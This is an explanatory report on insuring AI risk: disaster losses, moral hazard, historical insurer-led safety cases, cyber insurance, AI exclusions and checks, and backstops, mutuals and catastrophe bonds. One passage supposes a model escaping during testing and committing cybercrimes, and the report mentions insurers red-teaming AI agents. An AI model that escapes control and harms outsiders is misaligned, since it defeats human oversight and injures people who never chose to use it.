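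Debt makes a fall in value more dangerous. If a company borrows $800 million to build a $1 billion data centre and the data centre's value drops by a quarter, the owner loses its whole stake and the building is worth $50 million less than the loan. A loan on one data centre resembles the bonds that Moody's and Fitch downgraded in 2002, since it can depend on a single building and sometimes a single tenant. Investors in those bonds had worried about an attack on the building, but an undamaged, fully insured data centre could still lose its value because its tenant needed fewer chips.

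Trout and colleagues cite reports that the International Monetary Fund compared the AI boom to the dot-com bubble in October 2025, and that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, called an AI bubble a "key downside risk" to the American economy that December. They also cite a July 2026 report that the US Treasury had an internal paper on the dangers of an AI bubble. These warnings only indirectly support the idea that one AI failure would burst a bubble, because disappointing profits could burst it without any accident.

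### What the multi-trillion-dollar estimate rests on

In Trout and colleagues' worst case, about $100 billion of direct damage reduces American output by several trillion dollars over five years. This estimate is much less well supported than their account of insurance contracts. For comparison, they cite two hypothetical scenarios from the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies. One, from 2014, is a cyber catastrophe called the "Sybil Logic Bomb", and the other, which Lloyd's helped to produce in 2015, is a cyber attack on the American power grid. A blackout stops factories and shops immediately, whereas an AI failure followed by a retreat of insurers would mostly affect the economy through contracts and confidence.

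The paper lists four ways an AI disaster could cause a slowdown: a sudden withdrawal of insurance, stalled adoption of AI, a regulatory backlash and a rush by investors to sell. It does not say how much each would contribute, and its authors accept that the exact mechanism is hard to predict.

By a rough calculation, the estimated loss of $3 trillion would leave American output nearly 2% below forecast, on average, over five years. This uses the paper's assumption that output is $30 trillion a year and would grow by 2% a year without AI, for a total of about $159 trillion over the period. If AI investment halved, the economy would lose up to $200 billion a year, or $1 trillion over five years, though the real loss would be smaller because the United States imports some of the equipment. If share prices also fell by $10 trillion and households spent 3 cents a year less for each dollar lost,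 the economy would lose another $1.5 trillion over the same period.

Losses of several trillion dollars are therefore possible, but most of them would have to come from a stock market crash and a collapse in investment. The total would depend little on the size of the direct damage. A $1 billion failure could set off the same crash if it destroyed confidence in AI, while a $100 billion failure might not if investors thought the cause was easy to fix. So it would be a mistake to use the paper's ratio of thirty or more as a multiplier for other AI disasters.

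Trout and colleagues also give a figure for the slower harm that would result if insurers failed to develop good AI cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimates that this would cost the United States about $200 billion of output over a decade, or about a tenth of what the country could gain from AI. It started from an IMF estimate that AI will raise American output by up to 5.4% in ten years, or about $2 trillion, and assumed that the gain would shrink in proportion to a score for how ready the country's institutions are for AI.

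The method is crude because nobody has measured how much insurance affects that score. The company also sells AI insurance. Even so, the harm it describes is closer to what happened in 2002, when most lending continued but some worthwhile projects could not go ahead.

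## When insurers make their customers safer

Insurers gain from preventing accidents, but insurance can also make firms less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurance makes a firm safer only if the insurer's checks, prices and conditions increase care by more than cover reduces it. Insurers have managed this in some industries and failed in others. If they cannot make AI users more careful, they can do little to limit their losses except charge more or refuse cover.

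### What a precaution is worth

Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm to other people. Spending $20 million a year on safety would halve that chance and prevent an average of $50 million of harm a year, so the precaution is well worth its cost to society. How much the company itself would save depends on its insurance.

| Company's insurance | Its yearly saving from the precaution | Does the precaution pay? |
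|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million, because it can lose only its $1 billion | No |
| Full cover, at a price that reflects the precaution | $50 million, because the premium falls from $100 million to $50 million before expenses | Yes |
| Full cover, at a fixed price | Nothing | No |

Lawyers call the uninsured company "judgment-proof" because it could not pay the full damages. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it too little reason to be careful. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that once the damage exceeds a company's assets and insurance, the company has no financial reason to care about causing more. For example, the uninsured company would lose no more in a $20 billion disaster than in a $10 billion one.

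Fixed-price cover can be worse than none because of moral hazard. If the precaution cost only $3 million, the uninsured company would buy it to save $5 million, but the company with fixed-price cover would not.

The insurer does not have to price the risk exactly. A discount of a little over $20 million would persuade the company to take the precaution, which reduces expected claims by $50 million. The insurer could also refuse to sell cover without the precaution, and then it would only need to know that the precaution works.

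Even with a perfectly adjusted premium, the precaution would start to pay for itself only at about $3 billion of cover. The company's saving would rise from $5 million to just $6.5 million with $300 million of cover, which is roughly what OpenAI can reportedly buy. The company would be unlikely to buy $3 billion of cover by choice. Full cover would cost at least $100 million a year, while the company's own expected loss is $10 million.

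Insurers' incentive to make customers safer also depends on the law, because a liability insurer has no claims to prevent if courts would not hold its customer responsible for a kind of harm. Weil and Arnold (2025) similarly warned a California working group on AI policy that insurance without liability would probably not make companies bear the costs they cause.

### Which failures insurers can correct

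In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout argues that insurers can improve on a company's own decisions only if something is already distorting them. Trout did the research before joining the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. He finds most of these distortions among the companies that build the most advanced AI:

- The company could cause more harm than it could pay for, as in the example above.
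- Competitors can copy its safety research for free, so it does too little. An insurer that covers several competitors gains when all of them use the research.
- Every AI company would suffer if one of them caused a disaster like the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, but each would rather leave the cost of preventing it to the others.
- Its leaders underestimate rare disasters. In a race to build powerful systems, the company that moves fastest may also be the one that underestimates the danger most.

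Insurers have less need to push a company toward safety when its accidents hurt its own customers, because those customers can take their business elsewhere. If an AI coding tool crashes its buyers' systems, the seller loses sales. But if a model escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes, most of the victims never bought anything from the developer, so only the law makes the developer pay. Trout therefore expects insurers to do the most good by helping to prevent large, rare accidents that hurt outsiders.

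Whether insurers make their customers safer depends on the market. They put more work into one big policy than into many small ones, and industry insiders told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. Specialists and mutual insurers tend to prevent more losses than general insurers. Competition can discourage prevention, because a rival may poach a customer that an insurer has paid to make safer.

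Legal rules also affect whether insurers make their customers safer. In a negligence case, a company can sometimes avoid liability by hiding evidence or arguing that it followed normal practice, so its insurer may save more by spending on legal defense than on safety. An insurer that dominates an industry may even prefer low safety standards, because courts often judge negligence by what the industry usually does. Making companies liable without proof of fault removes much of these incentives.

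Studies of pollution insurance are consistent with Trout's theory. Firms sometimes became less careful when insurance covered small, frequent pollution, but insurance for rare disasters, such as leaks from storage tanks, appears to have reduced harm.

Trout concludes that insurers could do a lot of good with the leading AI developers but won't by default. Insurers would exclude the worst disasters, and the biggest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries that share their incentives. He thinks a narrow law would have to require a few developers to buy large amounts of cover against named catastrophes.

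Under this framework, insurers are less likely to improve safety at ordinary firms that use AI. A retailer that uses an AI agent to handle refunds buys a small policy from a general insurer, and many of the people the agent could harm are the retailer's customers, so the insurer has little reason to send an engineer to inspect the agent.

### Fires, cars, operating theatres and reactors

The case for insurers as safety regulators rests mainly on history. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes several industries in which insurers improved safety, though in most of them other things were changing too.

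In 1896, two years after founding Underwriters Laboratories, fire insurers set up the National Fire Protection Association. CSIS explains that the association's model codes have no legal force until state and local governments adopt them, which they almost always do. Insurers grade how strictly each community enforces its codes and set prices accordingly, so residents of a town with lax inspectors pay more. This is strong evidence that insurers influenced how Americans build, but weaker evidence of how many fires they prevented, because safer materials and better fire brigades also reduced fires.

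Car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959 to study how to reduce crashes and injuries. The institute publishes crash-test ratings, and insurers also lobbied for compulsory airbags. Insurers can gain from safety improvements that carmakers have little incentive to make. For example, a carmaker gets little reward for headlights that do not blind oncoming drivers, because the benefit goes to people in other cars, but an insurer that covers drivers in both directions pays for fewer crashes.

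Deaths per mile driven in the United States fell by 90% over the twentieth century, and Trout says insurers contributed. But the institute did not exist for more than half of that century, and roads, medicine and driving laws also improved. Insurance can also make drivers less careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a 2004 study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia that found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance.

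Better evidence comes from drivers who let their insurer monitor how they drive in return for a possible discount. They were already safer than average, and they became a further 30% safer once the monitoring started. That improvement matters more than their initial safety because it separates the effect of monitoring from the insurer's success in attracting good drivers.

In the 1910s, American states began making employers pay for workplace injuries, whoever was at fault. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. The laws also gave employers a reason to prevent accidents, so insurers deserve only part of the credit.

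The Closed Claims Project collected malpractice claims against anaesthetists from many insurers. A single hospital sees few anaesthesia disasters, so its doctors have little chance to notice a pattern. Trout and colleagues say the project turned the claims into best practices that helped sharply reduce deaths, while making insurance easier to get. Among these cases, it may be the most useful model for AI because the insurers needed to pool what they knew about the technology's failures, but did not need to understand the technology better than their customers did.

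Insurers are most closely involved in nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers, which a group of insurance companies runs, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by plant operators, covers other risks. Trout reports that critical safety incidents have fallen by more than 90% while plants have produced more energy, "in no small part thanks to insurers". But a federal regulator also supervises every plant, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement insurers caused.

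Insurers estimated the danger of reactor accidents better than the government did. In the 1970s they expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right, while the latest government report at the time put it at once in 20,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, the insurers' rate means a serious incident every four years, and the government's means one every 200.

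These successes depended on cooperation between insurers, which Trout himself calls the exception. A few big car insurers could agree to fund research, and the small number of reactors made it worthwhile to employ permanent engineers.

### What cyber insurance did for security

AI insurers often treat cyber insurance, which is more than two decades old, as their model. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that cyber insurers did little to make their customers safer, and predicts that AI insurers will find it even harder.

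Cyber insurers usually assess a customer with a long questionnaire, which often doesn't show whether the company has set up its safeguards properly. Because insurers can't tell good security from bad, they mostly base premiums on revenue and industry. A company that spends more on security therefore gets little or no discount, as with the fixed-price cover in the earlier example. An insurer that asks for a more thorough inspection may lose the customer to a less demanding rival.

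Cyber insurers also struggled to learn from experience. For years, American companies generally had to report breaches of personal data but not most other attacks, so insurers began by covering little except breaches. Ransomware claims then jumped in 2019 and 2020, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Insurers' own claims files were also unreliable, because the lawyers they provide after an attack sometimes do not want investigators to record which safeguards were missing, in case the victim's customers use the findings to sue.

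According to CSIS, Schwarcz and Wolff found that insurers arguably even financed the attackers by routinely reimbursing ransom payments.

Trout accepts the complaint about lawyers and says only new laws can fix it, but replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire. They have also agreed to require certain safeguards, including multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity besides a password. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* likewise credits insurers' unease with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard.

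Trout also defends crude pricing. If premiums rise with a company's size, a company that doubles its risky business pays more, even if the insurer cannot tell how careful it is. This gives the company a reason to do less risky business, but no reason to do it more safely.

Schwarcz and Wolff have the better argument about the first two decades of cyber insurance. Trout points out that it has been profitable, and in 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, American insurers' cyber claims came to only 32.4% of their cyber premiums. But an insurer can make money from badly protected customers by charging them enough. The newer scanning and security requirements are a better reason for optimism, although evidence of fewer break-ins would be more convincing.

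An insurer that insists on an audit may lose business when cover is plentiful, but customers will accept more checks when it is scarce. A frightening AI failure would make cover scarcer and so give insurers more power to demand safeguards, but it would also make many of them want to exclude AI altogether.

### The Malacca Strait on the war-risk list

Insurers can influence governments as well as customers. In June 2005 the Joint War Committee in London added the Malacca Strait, between Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore, to its list of dangerous waters. The strait carried about a third of world trade, and underwriters feared piracy and terrorism there. Fourteen months later the committee took it off the list, citing "long term" improvements in security, according to Insurance Journal's *Malacca Straits Removed from War Risk List* (2006).

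The three governments did a great deal in between. Ministers met in August 2005, and RSIS (2006), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes a further meeting in Jakarta that September. Navies ran coordinated patrols, and aircraft watched the strait under a scheme called "Eye in the Sky". *Burden Sharing, Security and Equity in the Straits of Malacca* (Khalid, 2006) reports an estimate by an official at Aegis, the security firm that advised the underwriters, that the three countries had invested more than $1 billion in equipment and training.

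Some of this was a response to insurers. Malaysia had lobbied against the listing because it feared higher premiums and damage to its economy. Malaysiakini's *Dropping of Malacca Strait 'war risk' listing hailed* quotes Syed Hamid, then Malaysia's foreign minister, as saying the countries had improved security "at least in order for people to have a better perception" of the strait.

But the improvement had begun before the listing. Jaques (2005), in *Fighting piracy*, noted that governments in the region were already stepping up security when the listing came. The International Maritime Bureau recorded 38 attacks in the strait in 2004 and 18 in 2005. Khalid adds that the bureau recorded none between the first quarter of 2005 and January 2006. If that is right, the attacks had stopped before insurers acted. Even in 2005, there was only about one attack for every 3,500 of the 62,621 ships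 that reported passing through.

The committee kept the strait on its list in early 2006. Ho (2006), in *Marine War Risk Insurance*, saw this as evidence of a gap between the real danger and the perceived one. Marine Link's *Malacca Straits Remains on At-Risk List* (2006) reported that the committee still considered the strait a terrorist target, a view that the absence of an attack could not easily disprove.

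The listing may also have cost shipowners less than governments feared. In *Additional Premium Areas* (2005), the London P&I Club told members with war-risk cover that they no longer had to declare voyages that only passed through the strait. Underwriters therefore seem to have influenced governments mostly by damaging the strait's reputation. They probably sped up the cooperation and made governments keep it visible, but they did not start it and cannot be credited with most of the fall in piracy.

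Even so, governments could work toward having a place removed from the committee's list. The process was not very clear, and Malaysia's transport minister called for more transparency shortly before the committee removed the strait, according to Seatrade Maritime's *Lloyd's drops Malacca war-risk listing*. The developer of a safer AI model has no similar goal to work toward, because ISO's exclusion applies however well a model performs.

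### Security rules and armed guards off Somalia

Insurers dealt more directly with shipowners during the wave of Somali piracy. Liability clubs had money at stake because they pay many of the claims that result when pirates hold ships and crews for ransom. West P&I's *Piracy* explains that the clubs' international group helped shipping organisations write security rules called "Best Management Practices". The rules advised ships to register with a naval coordination centre before entering the Gulf of Aden and to protect themselves against boarding.

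The guidance changed as the shipping industry learned more. The fourth edition, *BMP4*, updated the guidance from June 2010 and recognised that some protective measures do not suit every type of ship. Owners knew in advance what to do, and an insurer could check fairly easily whether a ship had registered or fitted the recommended protection.

Armed guards were more complicated because a ship has to follow the law of the country whose flag it flies, and those laws differed widely. According to The Swedish Club's *Piracy and use of armed guards* (2012), the Marshall Islands allowed guards but did not recommend them without a proper risk analysis, while the Bahamas neither banned nor recommended them. In guidance from London P&I Club (2013), the clubs told owners to assess the risk of each voyage, check any security company they decided to hire, and avoid contract terms that could endanger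 their cover. At least at that stage, insurers were mostly trying to make the use of guards safer.

When Somali gangs later resumed their attacks after a lull, Insurance Day's *Owners have legal duty to seek release of ransomed crews* reported experts' warnings that owners who ignored the security rules or did not hire guards could lose their cover. That threat gives owners a much stronger incentive than a small discount does.

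Prices gave a less useful signal. In September 2009, Insurance Journal reported that premiums for kidnap and ransom cover had fallen by about 30% during the monsoon, when rough seas kept pirates ashore. Aon expected them to rise again when the weather improved. A seasonal price can give an owner a reason to sail at a different time of year, but it doesn't reward an owner for protecting the ship.

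Ransom cover can also encourage crime, because kidnappers may demand more from a victim who has it. Trout's 2025 article cites anecdotal evidence that bans on kidnap insurance may have reduced kidnapping, but also research crediting the small group of insurers in this market with keeping the problem under control.

It is hard to say how many hijackings insurers prevented, because naval forces, including a European Union mission, patrolled the same waters and owners had their own reasons to protect their crews. The insurers' clearest contribution was to help turn scattered advice into one set of rules and attach consequences to breaking them. No comparable set of rules exists for AI. Schwarcz and Wolff say experts agree on little beyond broad ideas such as audits, testing and transparency.

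### What an AI exclusion does to a firm's caution

CSIS calls AI exclusions a form of regulation. A firm whose policy excludes AI might become more careful, stop using AI, or carry on without enough money to pay for the harm it could cause.

Suppose two firms use an AI system with a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm. A yearly check costing $20,000 would halve that chance. One firm has $50 million of assets and the other has $1 million. Both start with silent cover, at a price that takes no account of AI, so neither saves anything by paying for the check.

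After their insurers exclude AI, the larger firm would bear the whole loss. The check would save it an average of $50,000 a year, so it would start paying for the check. The smaller firm can lose only $1 million, so the check would save it only $5,000 a year, and it still wouldn't pay for it.

With the check, the larger firm would pay $20,000 a year and still have $50,000 in expected losses, so it should stop using AI if the AI saves it less than $70,000 a year. The smaller firm expects to lose only $10,000 a year of its own money, so it would keep using an AI system that saved it $15,000 a year, even though the system caused an average of $100,000 of harm a year. If the accident happened, the victims would recover at most $1 million of their $10 million loss.

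Exclusions therefore deter the firms with the most to lose, which are also the most able to compensate victims. A customer who asks specifically for proof of AI cover could still stop a smaller firm. A firm that has not noticed its new exclusion has no reason to change anything.

Exclusions also leave too much of the cost with AI developers' customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS says other AI developers offer similar terms. If the smaller firm pays $30,000 a year for a model, it could recover no more than $30,000 from the developer after a $10 million accident. The firm can add human checks or use the model for fewer tasks, but only the developer can fix the model. Some developers promise to cover copyright claims against their customers, but not claims over injuries, discrimination or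 fraud.

CSIS is right that a business may treat an uninsurable activity much like a banned one, but there is little evidence that this is happening with AI. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of possible errors and malfunctions. This shows that many firms are already cautious about AI failures, but it doesn't show that insurance exclusions, which few policies contain yet, have stopped them from using AI.

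In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Abraham and Sharkey say they think worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They expect separate AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did, into a $16.6 billion business in the United States. CSIS replies that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, which is much too slow given how fast firms are adopting AI. Even if Abraham and Sharkey are right that firms will be able to buy cover, the cyber market shows that insurers can sell a lot of it without making customers much safer.

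Regulators set conditions that firms must meet to keep operating, as the rules for ships off Somalia did. An AI exclusion only leaves a firm without cover for AI losses, so calling it "regulation" overstates what it does. CSIS makes much the same distinction and wants insurers to offer cover in return for safeguards that outsiders can check.

### What AI insurers check

The few insurers that sell AI cover check their customers in very different ways. Munich Re tests the AI system itself, as it did with a tool that screens mortgage applications, and pays if the system misses an agreed target. Beazley requires customers to answer structured questions about how they manage AI, an approach closer to the questionnaires that worked poorly in cyber insurance.

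Other insurers avoid customers they cannot inspect. Since October 2024, AXA XL has offered an addition to its cyber policy for firms that develop or run their own generative AI models. The addition does not cover firms that use outside services such as ChatGPT. An insurer can examine a model that its customer controls, along with the training data, but most businesses use models built by someone else.

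Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* says that AI insurers' approaches "have little in common" and that the insurers lack independent evaluations of models. A firm that has passed one insurer's checks may have to start again with another. Shared standards solved this problem for electrical equipment, because a manufacturer could show the same laboratory mark to every buyer and insurer.

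Trout and colleagues recommend a much more thorough process. Before selling cover, insurers would ask about a firm's safeguards and its staff's knowledge of AI, test how accurate its system is, and pay experts to try to make it misbehave (red teaming). They would give credit for audits against recognised standards, use test scores instead of past claims to set prices, and repeat the tests during the policy. They would also work with AI developers to monitor whether customers keep their safeguards switched on. Few insurers currently do all of this.

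Trout points out that insurers can test a live AI system more cheaply than a reactor. An insurer could send 10,000 fake refund requests to a retailer's AI agent and find that it wrongly approves 200. If the retailer changes the agent and a second test finds only 50 mistakes, both sides have useful evidence within days. But the test covers only the tricks the testers thought of, and the result may be out of date as soon as the developer updates the model.

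Tests are least informative for the most powerful models. According to CSIS, Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not properly evaluate these models, because developers restrict access to some and the best already score close to the maximum on many public tests. Gallagher Re said this left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

Nobody appears to have published a study showing that insurers' AI checks reduce losses. Trout and colleagues' case relies partly on precedents such as electrical standards and the Closed Claims Project. If checks halved a 1% yearly chance of a serious claim, an insurer would need to follow about 4,700 customers with checks and 4,700 without for a year to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The insurer would also have to account for careful firms being more willing to accept checks, just as safer drivers were more willing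 to let insurers monitor them.

The first convincing evidence may come from self-driving cars. Schwarcz and Wolff are sceptical about most AI insurance, but they think insurers could reliably model crashes involving these cars because the crashes are visible and may be frequent enough to study. Bad advice from a chatbot is much harder to count because the person who followed it may never learn that it was wrong.

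## Ways to keep cover available after a disaster

Even insurers that check their customers carefully may stop selling cover after a disaster, because they could not absorb the losses if they misjudged the next one. Governments have often responded with a backstop, a promise to pay losses above what private insurers will cover. AI developers could also insure one another, or pay investors to take on part of the risk. These arrangements are easier to agree on before a disaster than after, but nearly all of those for AI are still proposals.

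### How governments share terrorism losses

Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, American commercial insurers must offer terrorism cover, though customers can turn it down. In return, the government shares the largest losses. The current terms work like this:

1. The Treasury Secretary certifies that an attack was an act of terrorism.
2. The government pays nothing unless insured losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in a year.
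3. Each insurer first pays claims equal to 20% of the premiums it earned the year before on the types of policy the programme covers.
4. Above that amount, the government pays 80% of the claims and the insurer 20%, until total losses for the year reach $100 billion.

An insurer with $1 billion of those premiums and $700 million of claims would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million in all. The government would pay the other $400 million. It charges nothing in advance, but unless losses are very large, the Treasury must later recover much or all of its money through a surcharge on commercial premiums (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026).

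The programme has never paid a claim, because no attack has been certified since it began (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). Yet the Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that terrorism cover became widely available and largely affordable after the act passed, and that insurers greatly expanded their capacity. Some of that might have happened anyway, since investors were already putting new money into reinsurers in late 2001.

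Congress meant the programme to last three years. In 2005, the Treasury warned that renewing it unchanged would crowd out private innovation and capacity, Insurance Journal reported, but Congress has renewed it four times. The Congressional Research Service finds little sign of a private replacement. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence, which they do not describe, that it has created moral hazard. The concern makes sense because an insurer that takes on more risk in central Manhattan pays nothing extra for the government's promise. Any later surcharge would fall on customers regardless of how careful they had been.

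The US terrorism risk insurance programme expires at the end of 2027. On 29 June 2026 the House passed an extension to the end of 2034 (InsureReinsure, *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034*, 2026) by 373 votes to 15 (Recamara, *Senate committee clears TRIA extension as brokers flag market uncertainty*, 2026). The Senate passed a different version on 28 September without objection. Newsroom America reports that the House scheduled a further vote for the week of 7 December.

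Britain set up Pool Re in 1993, after IRA bombings drove commercial reinsurers out of the market. Insurers own it jointly and pay it premiums for the terrorism risk they pass on. After an attack that the British Treasury certifies, each insurer pays a set amount and Pool Re pays the rest from its reserves. Pool Re also pays the Treasury a fee to provide the money if those reserves run out. It has so far paid claims without using this guarantee. Because customers help pay for the guarantee in advance, Pool Re looks less like a subsidy than the American programme does.

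Neither scheme would cover most AI failures, because both cover only terrorism. CSIS notes that the American programme applies to cyberattacks certified as terrorism, and that Pool Re has covered physical damage from cyber terrorism since 2018. But if a faulty model gave thousands of accountants the wrong tax advice, there would be no attacker and no physical damage. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argued in a comment to the Treasury that the terrorism programme does not suit even ordinary cyber risk, and proposed a separate federal reinsurance programme for cyber risk.

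### The nuclear model

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 leaves much more of the cost with the industry. Congress passed it after private insurers declined to cover nuclear power on their own. According to Trout and colleagues, private insurance pays about the first $500 million of an accident and the nuclear industry pays roughly the next $13 billion. Operators pay towards the industry's share only after an accident, when they would owe about $140 million for each of the roughly 95 American reactors. Trout and colleagues assign the rest to the government, but the act sets no amount for it to pay. The act caps the industry's liability and leaves Congress to decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

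The Price-Anderson Act brought private insurers into a nuclear market they had refused to enter, and Trout and colleagues say it has earned the government a modest profit. But no accident has tested whether the industry could collect $13 billion from its members. Insurers paid about $70 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and operators have never had to contribute to the industry's share.

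CSIS proposes a similar structure for AI. It cites a sketch by Trout and colleagues with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions, but considers the exact figures less important than keeping the government's money above the industry's. Suppose the pool is $20 billion and one developer's model causes the loss:

| Total loss | Developer's insurers | All developers together | Government |
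|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $9.5 billion | Nothing |
| $30 billion | $0.5 billion | $20 billion | $9.5 billion |

In the earlier case, 1,000 firms each lose $10 million, for a total of $10 billion. If developers shared the pool's cost of about $9.5 billion by their estimated shares of the business market, the one with 40% would owe $3.8 billion, the one with 27% about $2.6 billion, and the one with 21% about $2 billion. If the developer with 21% had caused the failure, its competitors would pay about $7.5 billion for its mistake. That would give them a strong reason to insist on safety standards across the industry, but it could also ruin a small competitor that had done nothing wrong.

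These layers would pay only for harm the developer was legally liable for. If its contracts limited each customer's claim to a year of fees, the 1,000 firms would recover very little, even if the pool were large. Congress would have to override those limits for named disasters or let the pool pay the firms directly. Trout and colleagues suggest making developers liable for certain catastrophic harms without proof of fault, as the law does for nuclear accidents.

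AI is also harder than nuclear power to fit into such a scheme. Everyone knows where the reactors are and who runs them, but a developer can publish a model that anyone may copy. If the developer is foreign, it might not be possible to collect a $2 billion contribution from it under American law. A reactor accident also happens at one place and time, whereas a model defect can hurt thousands of firms over many months.

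Suppose the backstop applies once a single model failure causes $1 billion of losses. A model miscalculates tax for eight months, and clients bring 30,000 claims averaging $50,000, or $1.5 billion in total. If accountants' own mistakes caused 40% of those losses, the model failure caused only $900 million and the backstop would not apply. If losses fell just below the threshold, insurers would want to count every claim, and the government would have reason to dispute them. CSIS wants the law to define in advance which failures qualify, how large the total must be and who decides. It fears that lawsuits over the trigger could otherwise take up the scheme's first decade.

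CSIS proposes preparing the law now but waiting for better loss data before putting the backstop into effect. With that delay, the backstop might start only after insurers had withdrawn. Congress took 14 months to act after September 2001, and the American reinsurance plan for Gulf shipping was still not running about two months after its announcement. A sensible compromise would be to pass the definitions and the industry layer first and decide the government's share later.

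Trout and colleagues suggest that the government could demand security measures, transparency and a premium in return for its promise. It could also share summary scores from classified tests of AI models, which no private insurer could produce. Whether the government covers the first losses also matters. Ukraine's state banks do so under the Black Sea shipping scheme, which makes cover cheap. But an AI developer would have less reason to prevent a failure if the government paid first.

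### Developers insuring one another

Insurers cannot withdraw from a market as easily if their customers own them. When reinsurers stopped covering the war in Ukraine, for example, most liability clubs kept covering it for the shipowners who own them, though with lower limits. AI developers could set up a similar mutual insurer, but they have little reason to do so while each can rely on its own money.

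*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes a law that would apply only to the few companies building the most advanced models. Each would need a minimum of about $2 billion of cover against named catastrophes, including chemical or biological attacks, the failure of critical infrastructure and widespread failures of AI agents. The insurer would need a high credit rating, and a developer could not use a subsidiary that insures only its parent.

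Trout argues that a law requiring many businesses to buy about $100 million of general AI cover would do much less good. Insurers would compete to sell it, but would exclude the worst disasters and wait for claims instead of studying the risk.

After talking to insurers, Trout expects that a few might sell up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, at an annual price of 6% to 10% of the limit. Above about $500 million, the market would probably fail. At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, if anyone sold it. Trout suggests that the government encourage developers to form a mutual and, if they don't, force insurers to share the risk through a joint underwriting association. Insurers formed American Nuclear Insurers in much the same way.

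The plan depends on that threat. Without it, if insurers withdrew after a disaster, developers could not obey the law, and the rule meant to keep cover available could shut down the industry. Trout calls halting AI development for lack of insurance a "pyrrhic victory".

A mutual with five members would not spread the loss very far. A $2 billion claim would cost each member $400 million, perhaps in the same month that frightened customers cancelled their contracts with all five. Cover of $2 billion also might not make a precaution worth its cost. In the earlier example of a company with $1 billion of assets, that cover would triple the yearly saving from the precaution to $15 million, still less than the $20 million cost. The mutual would have to require the precaution as a condition of cover.

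Trout also considers whether insurers would lobby to weaken liability law, and cites a study that found surprisingly little evidence that they influenced the American legal reforms of the 1970s and 1980s. Trout is more worried that private oversight would stunt public regulation, but replies that the threat of regulation can make private oversight stricter, and that governments sometimes adopt standards that insurers developed first. The threat helps only if the government keeps enough expertise to make it believable, and the mutual would be hiring from the same few experts.

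Shipowners' liability clubs are another model. The first dates from 1855, when owners faced new legal liabilities that ordinary insurers did not want to cover. According to *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026), the clubs share claims above $10 million among themselves and buy reinsurance that extends cover to $3.1 billion. Members have also agreed to contribute more if a claim exceeds that, up to about $9 billion.

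Afroze proposes compulsory mutual pools for AI in finance, health care and employment. A company would have to join if, for example, it used AI for more than 10,000 employment decisions a year. Victims would claim from the pool without proving fault, and the pool could then recover money from negligent members. Each pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim, all the pools would share the next $450 million, and reinsurers would cover the rest.

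These pools would include the ordinary firms that Trout's law leaves out, and could pay victims faster than courts do. But one faulty model could cause claims in all three pools at once, whereas one shipwreck rarely makes another more likely. A $10 billion failure would leave $9.5 billion for reinsurers to cover, and they might by then have stopped covering AI. The pools could handle claims from a biased hiring tool or a faulty diagnostic system used by a few hospitals, but they would need a government backstop for a failure that hit many firms at once.

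### Selling the risk to investors

A catastrophe bond lets investors do the job of a reinsurer. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes a version for AI in which investors put money into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets. The AI developer pays the investors a yearly fee, called a coupon. If a defined disaster happens, the company pays out some or all of the money to cover the losses. Otherwise, investors get their money back when the bond ends.

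Catastrophe bonds can keep cover in place after a disaster elsewhere because investors have already handed over the money. They cannot cancel out of fear, as an insurer can at renewal, although they will probably want a higher coupon on the next bond. Google's parent company has already used such bonds for earthquakes.

Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year on an AI bond and would want four to six times that amount on top:

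2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

The coupon would therefore be five to seven times the expected loss, which leaves investors four to six times the expected loss on top of the expected loss itself. Reti and Weil put that extra amount at roughly two to five times the expected loss for existing bonds, with the highest multiples for new or poorly understood risks. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover in total, at most a third of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Reti runs a company that measures AI risk, so he stands to gain from that growth.

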